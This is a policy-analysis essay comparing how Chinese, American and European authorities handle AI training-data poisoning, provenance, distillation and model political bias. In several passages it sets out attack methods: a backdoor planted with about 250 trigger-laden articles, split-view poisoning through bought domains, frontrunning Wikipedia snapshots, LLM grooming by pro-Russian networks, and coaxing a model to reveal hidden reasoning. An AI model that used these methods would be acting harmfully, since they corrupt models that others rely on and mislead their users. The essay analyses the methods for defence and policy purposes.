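| Detection and removal of poisoned data | Tampering | Recommended, and optional in an assessment |

The last row is the most surprising, given how much Chinese officials have said about poisoning. The data standard describes the threat well, distinguishing attackers who add large amounts of mislabeled or irrelevant data to make a model worse overall from those who add data with particular features to make it go wrong on particular inputs. But it only recommends that developers look for either kind of poisoning, so a developer could skip the search and still comply.

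In 2025, the services standard introduced a backdoor inspection, which TC260-003 had not required. The inspection is stronger on paper, but the assessor only reads the developer's technical plans and records to see whether it took place. Nobody has to plant a harmless test backdoor and see whether the developer finds it.

The data standard also requires access controls, backups, and encryption of data in transit. These measures make it harder for an intruder to get at the data inside the company. The standard doesn't mention hashes or digital signatures, which would reveal changes to the data.

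An attacker could publish 250 bland articles about gardening, each with an odd trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The articles would contain nothing political, obscene or discriminatory, so the source would be acceptable and the filter should leave them in. A sample of 4,000 from a large corpus would probably contain none of them, and any it did contain would pass. If someone later discovered the backdoor, the recorded web addresses would help them find and remove the articles, but those records would not reveal the backdoor.

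### The 2026 campaign

The filing rules also did little about retrieval manipulation like the Apollo-9 case, but the regulator's campaign against AI abuses went further. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported the start of the four-month campaign on April 30. It was the second in two years. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the new targets.

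gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* has a fairly full English text of the notice. The regulator's idea of poisoning covers tampering with training data, forging authoritative data and malicious marketing through GEO. It also went after people who sell poisoning tools or tutorials, and chatbots that don't cross-check the sources they cite or link to them. This is a broad definition, but it does include the trade that the television exposé had uncovered. A separate heading covered open-source platforms that fail to vet the datasets people upload.

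The regulator's July 6 report on the first phase, carried by Xinhua, gives a few examples along with totals. Officials in Zhejiang had companies fix problems with training data and poisoning, and Jiangsu opened a channel for the public to report poisoning. DeepSeek built anomaly detection into its data collection and preprocessing to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models. The data standard recommends a similar measure but does not require it. The regulator did not say whether DeepSeek's detection had caught anything.

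The second phase targeted AI-generated content. By September 2, according to the regulator's report, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The published cases include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and vulgar remakes of classic novels, but none involves training data. The report credits several chatbots, including Doubao and Qianwen, with strict review of their raw training text, but gives no figures. On the public evidence, the regulator has acted far more against AI output than against poisoned training sets.

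### Traceability, liability and scarce text

The rules make it easier to trace training data and hold people accountable for it. A developer who follows them can give an inspector the address of a web page, the contract for a purchased dataset and the label of the batch in which either was used. Many of the datasets that Western researchers use are not documented this well. If a supplier's data turns out to be bad, the developer can hold the supplier to a written commitment. Named people also sign the developer's own assessment, which gives them a reason to ask awkward questions before launch.

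Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, wants to go further in the same direction. In China Daily's *AI data 'poisoning' requires greater attention* (2026), Xiao proposes ranking sources by credibility, giving less weight to data of unknown origin or removing it, and certifying training sets. Xiao also thinks the regulations have not caught up with GEO poisoning. A ranking would help against anonymous junk, but it would also demote accurate anonymous reports, such as an engineer's warning about a crack in a dam.

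Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely developers follow the rules. The translators of the services standard at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The evidence that good Chinese text is scarce is weaker than I would expect from how often people repeat the claim, usually along with the complaint that strict rules make it scarcer.

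Zhang Xi's 1.3% figure is the share of Chinese text in large-model datasets, so it doesn't measure the amount of Chinese text or its quality. In a hypothetical collection of 10 trillion tokens, 1.3% would still be 130 billion tokens.

Officials treat data as a constraint. The regulator's campaign notice lists a lack of high-quality text among the faults in training data, which is an odd fault to police because developers can't fix it by deleting data. The draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*, which CSET (2026) translated, treats data as a growing bottleneck, but it mainly concerns data for industry and for machines such as robots, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of ordinary Chinese prose.

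The second half of the complaint is easier to support, because any filter also removes acceptable text. If 3% of a million documents are prohibited, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will remove 28,500 prohibited documents and 48,500 acceptable ones. The remaining data would easily pass both sampling checks, but the developer would lose 5% of its usable text. Real error rates could be higher or lower, and would probably be highest for writing about politics and history, where the keywords appear most often.

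The rules limit how often a finished model may refuse reasonable questions, but not how much reasonable text a developer may discard from the training data. A cautious company therefore has an incentive to filter too much. The requirement to add domestic data partly offsets this, because a developer who wants to use more foreign text must also find more domestic text.

A newer proposal is meant to increase the supply of training data. On November 26, 2026, the National Data Administration opened a draft policy on data for AI to public comment. According to an AI-generated summary on the news site DoNews, the draft would clarify which lawfully obtained data developers may use for training, encourage them to pay for high-quality data, and guard against data poisoning and tampering.

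## Reading the American agencies on tampered data, copied models and political bias

American developers face no federal equivalent of China's 31 risks, and they don't have to submit a report on their training data to the federal government before launching a chatbot. The government has still said a lot about where AI data comes from, for three different reasons. Its cybersecurity agencies give engineering advice on keeping data unaltered. Some of the same agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, which is a complaint about ownership. The White House and the Commerce Department are concerned with the political opinions that models express.

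### The May 2025 guide

Most of the engineering advice is in the guide *AI Data Security*. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, CISA (the agency that helps protect civilian government networks and infrastructure) and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, such as defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They face no penalty for ignoring it.

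The agencies sort the dangers into three areas. The first is the data supply chain, where data collected by someone else may already be bad when it arrives. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. The third is data drift, in which the data a working model receives changes over time and no longer resembles the data it learned from. A model that monitors a dam would face drift if its sensors switched from feet to meters.

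The NSA and its partners suggest using the speed of a change to distinguish drift from an attack, since gradual changes usually mean drift and abrupt ones suggest an attacker. This should work against a crude attack, but an attacker could make small changes over several months, and a backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

The guide then recommends ten practices. The table applies each of them to the newspaper article about the dam.

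| Practice | What it would do for the dam article |
| --- | --- |
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Record which newspaper it came from and what happened to it afterward |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Reveal any change made after the first hash |
| Sign the data and every revision | Show whose key approved each change |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Make it harder to alter the article during processing |
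| Classify data and control access | Limit which employees can open or edit it |
| Encrypt data | Keep outsiders from reading it |
| Store data on certified devices | Protect the saved copy |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask the names of people in it |
| Delete data securely | Stop the drive's next owner from recovering it |
| Reassess the risks regularly | Prompt the developer to look for new threats |

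Most of these are standard precautions for any valuable file. The first three are specific to the history of the data, and they work best together. When the article arrives, the developer calculates its hash and signs the record. If an employee later removes the adverts from the page, the edited version becomes a new entry with a note of the change and the employee's signature. The original stays in place.

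The agencies want these entries in an append-only log, which people can add to but can't rewrite undetected. A common method is to include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops if the check fails. An insider who changed "cracked" to "sound" would then have to sign the change or leave a visible break in the chain.

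### Swapped pages and stored hashes

Hashes are also the guide's main defense against split-view poisoning. Someone who bought the dam newspaper's lapsed web address could post a page there saying the dam is sound, and developers using any dataset that listed the address would then download the new page. According to the NSA guide, buying enough addresses to poison a dataset this way often costs about $1,000, and can cost as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a large collection of captioned images.

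To prevent this, the curator publishes a hash of the original article alongside its address. The developer's software hashes whatever it downloads and discards the page if the two hashes differ. The curator should also sign the list of hashes, because otherwise an attacker who got hold of the list could replace the hashes too.

The check rejects innocent changes as well as malicious ones, so the article would also fail if the newspaper had only corrected a spelling mistake. If 100,000 pages in a dataset of a million addresses had changed for ordinary reasons and 50 because of an attacker, the developer would discard 100,050 pages to remove the 50 malicious ones. That may be worthwhile, but the losses grow as the list ages and are greatest among pages that people update often, such as news.

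Hashes don't help against a related trick that the agencies call frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot and hope that no volunteer corrects it in time. If the edit survives, the hash is computed from the false text, and the snapshot still passes the check. The guide cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies advise taking the snapshot of articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

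Crawled web text is harder to check because there is no curator's version to compare a page with. It also makes up most of the text, at least in the Olmo mix. The agencies recommend looking for consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites. But a story that a government placed in 200 newspapers would easily pass this test, while an engineer's lone report of a crack would fail. The agencies advise organizations that can't do the necessary checks not to use crawled data for now. They also concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering text at this scale.

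Two of the other recommendations look weak. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data, which a supplier could honestly do without checking. They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. In a later experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor almost regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on, so extra data is probably a poor defense against backdoors. The guide does not report tests of its own practices. The US government has funded detection research elsewhere, for instance through TrojAI, an intelligence program on finding backdoors in finished models.

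### Testimony on a shared weakness

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's data strategy in April 2026. Staheli (2026), of the research center MIT Lincoln Laboratory, took a similarly technical view in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, telling the commission that data poisoning is a general problem in machine learning, not one unique to models from China or any other country. Staheli added that backdoors can even arise by accident, for instance when a model learns a strange association from mislabeled examples.

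Staheli was concerned that American developers depend on the same data. Many start from overlapping snapshots of the web, often from one major crawler, and then apply their own filters. Poisoning or large-scale censorship of that shared text could affect many models that look independent. In Staheli's view, Chinese companies have more control over how they generate and collect data. This might make their data harder for outsiders to poison, but presumably also makes it easier for the Chinese government to shape.

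As a remedy, Staheli asked developers to disclose at least the broad sources of their data, how they collected it and how they filtered it. The Chinese standards require much more detail, including an address for each item from the web. But Chinese developers keep their records for assessors and officials, whereas Staheli wants information that can help people across the industry trace poisoned data.

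### Six companies accused of copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI took a much harsher tone in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 8, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale in this case and to the companies' unauthorized use of services.

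According to the advisory, the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes another method, in which a model is asked to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. This can reveal reasoning the provider meant to hide.

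The companies also allegedly used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. These appear to be the same kind of business as the relay services that China's Ministry of State Security had warned against three months earlier. The ministry feared that the services would leak Chinese users' data, while the American agencies complain that they hide users' identities.

This accusation could be true even if nobody poisoned any data, and any company that distilled a model knows exactly where its data came from. Under China's own standards, developers should keep records when they fine-tune on another model's output. If the six companies did so, those records should contain good evidence for or against the accusation.

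Some of the advisory's details are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while the original V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't disprove the central claim, but they are careless in a document that assigns blame.

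The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, knowing about the copying is different from directing it, and the agencies describe even Beijing's knowledge as only likely.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copying is less useful. This complicates the American position on data integrity because it comes close to data poisoning. The developer would be changing text that it expects someone to train on, to make the resulting model worse.

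It could also hurt ordinary customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The provider would then give altered answers to 900 distillers and about 10,000 innocent customers. The distillers might cope better than the customers, since the agencies report that distillers already use software to look for such countermeasures.

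### The Chinese defense

China's government had begun to respond before the advisory came out. In a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. The spokesperson also called them a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

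Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives an American official's account of talks in Chengdu, China, that same month. US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, a Chinese spokesperson again told Washington to stop "making false accusations and smearing China", according to Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026).

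Distillation itself isn't illegal, as the Reuters report notes, so the dispute is largely about contracts and access. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competitors. The Chinese claim of a double standard is harder to assess because the Commerce Ministry named no American distillers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models. But Chinese companies release those models for others to use, so building on them doesn't involve getting around a ban on access. The practice does show that faults in a Chinese model, including any caused by deliberately altered answers, could spread into American products.

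### How much copying explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

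Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. It also found that the government encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell companies to use American models. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train an Alibaba model.

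That is good evidence that researchers use American models' output and can do so cheaply, but it doesn't show how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from copying. The best test would be to train the same model with and without that output. Only the developers could do this, and they have obvious reasons not to publish an embarrassing result.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the results offer a little indirect evidence of copying. CAISI (2026) found that the model roughly matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it performed more like a model from eight months earlier. A copied model might well do better on familiar problems than on new ones, but so might a model whose developers had practiced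 on the public tests or had chosen to report the ones on which it did well.

Even a precise estimate would not settle the policy argument. The September advisory warned that copying strengthens China's "military and cyberattack capabilities", which could be true even if distillation explained only a fifth of the progress. But blocking access would set Chinese developers back much further if distillation explained nearly all of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, hoped for such a setback in April 2026, when he argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that models built on distillation may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at stopping it.

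### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

Kratsios also brought politics into the dispute over copying in his White House memo. According to Axios, he warned that distillation can strip out the safeguards that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That language comes from the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025.

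The order sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate when the evidence is uncertain. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can easily see them.

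The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI, so it takes a side on questions that scholars and voters still dispute. But it also cites a real failure, in which one company's image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because of how the company had trained it.

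In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, told agencies how to apply the order. An agency buying a model should ask for basic documentation, such as the developer's acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and its limits. Users also need a way to report answers that break the two principles. The order itself lets developers comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results, and tells officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke the terms and did not fix the problem, the developer pays for taking the model out of service.

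Little of this concerns the origin of training data. The neutrality principle prohibits judgments that developers *intentionally* put into a model, so a slant picked up from ordinary web text would not obviously violate it. The truth-seeking principle could still apply if the slant made factual answers wrong.

The cybersecurity agencies had already mixed the two subjects slightly. In a passage on statistical bias, the NSA guide cites an earlier executive order, from January 2025, as a mandate for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Those words come from the order's statement of purpose, so "mandate" is rather strong. The guide recommends only statistical remedies, such as auditing the data and checking that it represents the subject fairly. These would help with a model that underestimates floods because its records come mostly from dry years, but not with deciding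 what counts as an engineered social agenda.

### Scoring Chinese models for Party narratives

The government has also tested foreign models for political bias. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The evaluators used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

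The "four times" figure sounds alarming without the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, so most of its answers did not match them. The American models must also have repeated some of these talking points, because the comparison requires their rate to be above zero.

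In November 2025, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with more questions and a "CCP alignment score", which it defines as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and still lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it changed the questions and the list of narratives.

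The average also doesn't show how the talking points are spread across answers. Suppose each question has four relevant talking points. A model that repeats one in every answer scores 25%, and so does a model that repeats all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. The second model would be much more misleading on a few subjects. CAISI labels the result "censorship", although repeating a talking point is not the same as withholding information, and a government's talking points can be true.

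The gap between languages is perhaps the most useful finding. A company that uses Kimi only in English would learn little from its score in Chinese, and people who use it in Chinese have more reason to worry than people who use it in Spanish. Readers cannot tell from the gap where the slant came from. Kimi may have learned it from Chinese news text or from fine-tuning meant to satisfy Chinese rules, or Moonshot may have filtered opposing accounts out of the training data.

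The two CAISI evaluations of newer DeepSeek and Moonshot models from 2026 include no political score. The April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI produced with Britain's AI Security Institute in July, covers only hacking. Applying the 2025 political scores to these later models would therefore be a guess.

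*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes more recent tests by Vals AI, a private evaluation company. Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages, varied what it told the models about the user, and scored each model from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Asked whether China violates human rights, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively. This answer is a counterexample to the common assumption that every Chinese model refuses to criticize Beijing.

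Other models do behave much as people expect. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen has "no memory" of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989, and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh, a character critics use to mock Xi Jinping.

Vals AI is open about its viewpoint. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, favors government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By this measure, an accurate statement favorable to Beijing could count as pro-China. The test is useful for someone choosing a model, but the score measures political position more than accuracy.

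When NIST announced CAISI's scores, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department was promoting American models while also testing their competitors, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The complaints about copying and propaganda are also in some tension, since one might expect models largely copied from Claude and GPT to share their political outlook. Both complaints can still be true, because the skills that the agencies say the companies copied are mostly ones like coding, mathematics and reasoning, and a developer can train in political caution afterward. The House committees found, more generally, that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. This is possible, but a buyer would need to know which behavior to look for before the warning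 could affect a decision.

### The comparison with China

The American neutrality order seems similar to the Chinese rules in some respects. Both governments decide which political slants are unacceptable, and both leave the key terms vague. The meaning of "dogma" in the American order can depend on who is in office, much as Chinese officials decide what harms the "national image". The American order could also affect people who never deal with the federal government, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model might give everyone the one that federal buyers prefer.

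Defenders of the order can reply that it governs federal purchasing and does not require anyone to get permission to publish a model. The order states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. An American company can decline federal contracts and sell a model with any political slant, or release the weights for free. In China, a company must file with the regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could shape opinion. A government also has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what its citizens publish, though US courts limit the conditions it can attach to a contract.

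This reply is persuasive about the law as written but weaker as a prediction of how companies will behave, because a supplier that depends on federal contracts may avoid controversial answers without anyone ordering it to. Finding out whether that has happened would require comparing versions of the same models, including those sold to the public, from before and after the order on questions the order treats as political.

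The two systems also treat training text differently. Under the Chinese rules, an accurate foreign report that officials hid a crack in a dam could count as a failing item before training starts. The American order does not list forbidden text, and as written, its truth-seeking principle favors a model that describes the crack correctly, even if that embarrasses the officials. But a federal agency would decide whether the answer met the contract, and that agency might be the one that runs the dam.

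## Reading European authorities on foreign manipulation and product safety

European governments divide this subject between two sets of officials. Diplomats and intelligence analysts track foreign influence campaigns, and have begun to warn that some campaigns target AI models. Regulators treat AI as a product, and the EU's AI Act will require some developers to guard against data poisoning. Russian attempts to get a website's articles into a chatbot are mostly a problem for the diplomats and analysts, while doctored data in software that controls a dam's floodgates is a problem for the regulators.

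### Foreign campaigns aimed at AI

The analysts' main concept is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reports on annually. EEAS (2026) defines it as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behavior that could harm values, procedures or political processes. The behavior must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, but the content doesn't have to be false. If a foreign government used hundreds of fake accounts to spread an accurate report of a crack in a dam, that could count as FIMI. A foreign broadcaster that published the same report openly probably shouldn't count, because it wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

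The service recorded 540 incidents in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and saw signs that the rest were coordinated with networks linked to one or the other. AI played a part in 147 incidents, up from 41 in 2024. In almost all the examples, people used AI to write articles, clone voices or fake videos. The sample is selective, since 88% of the recorded content came from X, partly because X's data is easier to get.

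The exception is Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that pose as a news aggregator. EEAS says the network "is suspected of" flooding the web with multilingual text to influence AI training data, a practice it calls LLM grooming. In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes without qualification that operators are grooming language models. Commentators in China similarly left out the "may" when describing their security ministry's notice. Kallas also writes of manipulating the results people get from these tools, which could cover retrieval as well as training, but the EEAS analysts mention only training data.

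Portal Kombat published about 10,000 articles a day in 2025 across 101 websites. Few people read them, but the same analysts found that most of the operations they follow also fail to attract real readers, including several that nobody in the report suspects of grooming AI models. Low readership is therefore weak evidence that the text is meant for machines. Cheap automation or contractors paid by volume could explain the output just as well. Measurements of web archives and chatbots are better evidence of whether the text reaches models, but they can't establish what its publishers intended.

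VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, covers both routes in its early 2025 report *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*. The report has firmer evidence on retrieval. It cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that some chatbots had used Portal Kombat pages as sources for their answers. VIGINUM adds that chatbots often link to sources without first checking their quality. Such links can make an answer look better supported than it is.

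VIGINUM complains that developers say little about the training data they use. It mentions deliberate attacks on that data only in passing and is more concerned that AI-written text will accidentally pollute later training sets and make models worse. The EU's diplomatic service contributed a page to the same report, and mentions Portal Kombat there only as an amplifier of a fake video of Moldova's president. In its own report a year later, the service raised the suspicion that the network was targeting AI training.

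The EU's main policy plan on the subject doesn't mention either route. The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), issued jointly with Kallas, treats AI mostly as a source of deepfakes and other synthetic content, and training data only as a copyright problem for the media. It notes that people increasingly get their news from generative AI but proposes nothing to stop foreign campaigns from influencing the answers.

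Members of the French parliament have shown more interest. One Assemblée nationale report has a heading on data poisoning as a form of foreign interference, and another lists the corruption of AI systems as a medium-term problem.

### State text under another name

Two Chinese operations in the EU report matter for provenance, although the analysts describe them as attempts to reach human readers. In the first, about twelve apparently independent websites used AI to paraphrase and translate articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and published them as original work. Investigators traced the sites to a domain registered by a state-owned company that CGTN and CCTV had set up. The second, Paperwall, runs fake local news sites. According to EEAS, Paperwall added 108 domains aimed at 40 more countries and fills many of them with translated text from Russian sources, including state media.

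If a developer crawled one of the twelve sites, the provenance record would not list CGTN. Deduplication probably wouldn't match the article to the CGTN original, because paraphrasing and translation change most of the words. Finding the real source takes the kind of work the investigators did, such as looking up who registered a domain. Few developers could do that for millions of sites, but they could check their sources against domains that investigators have already exposed.

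The same difficulty weakens the EU's bans on Russian state media. A ban on broadcasting RT in Europe doesn't remove its old articles from web archives, and Portal Kombat republishes Russian state media content under its own domain names.

### The AI Act's duty to resist poisoning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses poisoning more explicitly than the influence plans do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behavior. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data and on pretrained components they build into the system. Article 10, which covers data quality, requires developers to keep track of how they collected the data and where it came from, look for harmful biases, and make the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose.

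The EU has postponed both articles. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems the Act lists by use, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices or lifts had until August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, mainly because the technical standards developers would use to show compliance weren't ready. The Democracy Shield, written before the change, gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Act will apply.

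Software that controls the gates of a dam supplying drinking water would probably be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure, so its developer would have to meet the duty from December 2027. A general chatbot that wrongly tells residents the dam is sound would not be high-risk for that reason alone. The strongest European rule on poisoning therefore doesn't cover the case that worries Kallas. The rule might cover a high-risk system built on the same model, if the planted text affected how that system worked.

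The words "where appropriate" are also vague. The Act sets no detection rate and doesn't require a test with planted samples. For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own systems, as they can under the Chinese standards. National authorities can inspect them, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large should encourage developers to look for poisoning, but developers still can't tell from the Act how much checking is enough.

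### What a public training summary shows

Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have a different duty under Article 53. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, even if the model is free and open-source. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The postponement for high-risk systems doesn't affect this duty.

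The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed private data, used their customers' data or trained on other models' output. For websites they crawled themselves, they describe the crawler and the collection period, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also explain how they dealt with copyright objections and illegal content.

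If a crawler collected text from a million domains, the summary would name 100,000. Portal Kombat publishes about 3.65 million articles a year, mostly under one domain, so that domain would probably be listed if the crawler had saved much of its content. A journalist could then ask the developer what happened to those articles. But Storm-1516, another pro-Russian operation, spreads its content over fake news sites, and five of its networks have 453 websites in total. If each site had only a few dozen pages, all of them could fall below the cutoff, as could a single site with 250 poisoned pages.

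The summary also omits individual page addresses, hashes, a history of changes, and the number of a site's pages that survived filtering. It gives the amount of text only in wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in the same band could differ ten-thousandfold in the amount of training text. A developer who starts from an archive such as Common Crawl can mostly just name it, which tells readers little about which of its billions of pages the developer used.

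These gaps make more sense given the summary's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests find out whether a developer used their material. A publisher can search for its own domain, but someone looking for sabotage usually doesn't know which domain to search for. Regulators can also request the technical documentation that many developers must keep on the type and provenance of their data and on how they selected and cleaned it. That documentation isn't public, and open-source developers are exempt from preparing it unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

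The EU asks for less detail than the Chinese standards, which require an address for each web page, but it makes more information public. Anyone in Europe, not only an inspector, can see a list limited to the biggest sources.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The technical agencies offer more practical help. To protect against poisoning, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) using reliable sources, controlling all the data that goes into a model, and removing suspicious samples. It also suggests enlarging the dataset to dilute the poisoned samples, much as the NSA guide does, but cautions that this works better against attacks that make a model worse overall than against backdoors. The later experiment with about 250 poisoned documents supports that caution.

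Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also covers models that someone has already poisoned. In addition to using trusted sources, its *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023) suggests searching for triggers, retraining on clean data, and pruning, which removes parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use. These methods can help a company that downloads a model without seeing its training data. However, triggers are hard to find when they could be any phrase in any language.

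ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommended in its 2024 guide on generative AI that developers protect the integrity of training data and model files. It also advised against retraining a model while it is in use. Such retraining can let users change the model through what they type, as they did with Microsoft's Tay. In 2025 ANSSI and the BSI published design principles for systems built on language models, which advise developers not to trust a model's inputs blindly. That advice is relevant to retrieval, where the input may be a web page written by an attacker.

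In *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from February, ANSSI said it knew of no incident in which an attacker had tampered with a generative model's training data. It still saw a risk, including the sabotage of working systems, and cited the 250-document result. It separately considered the possibility that false AI-written content online could pollute training data without any attack.

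The EU's diplomats published their suspicion about Portal Kombat a month later. The two positions are compatible, because filling the open web with articles doesn't involve breaking into anyone's systems, so a cybersecurity agency might not count it as an incident. A reader who saw only one of the documents could still be misled about how much European authorities know.

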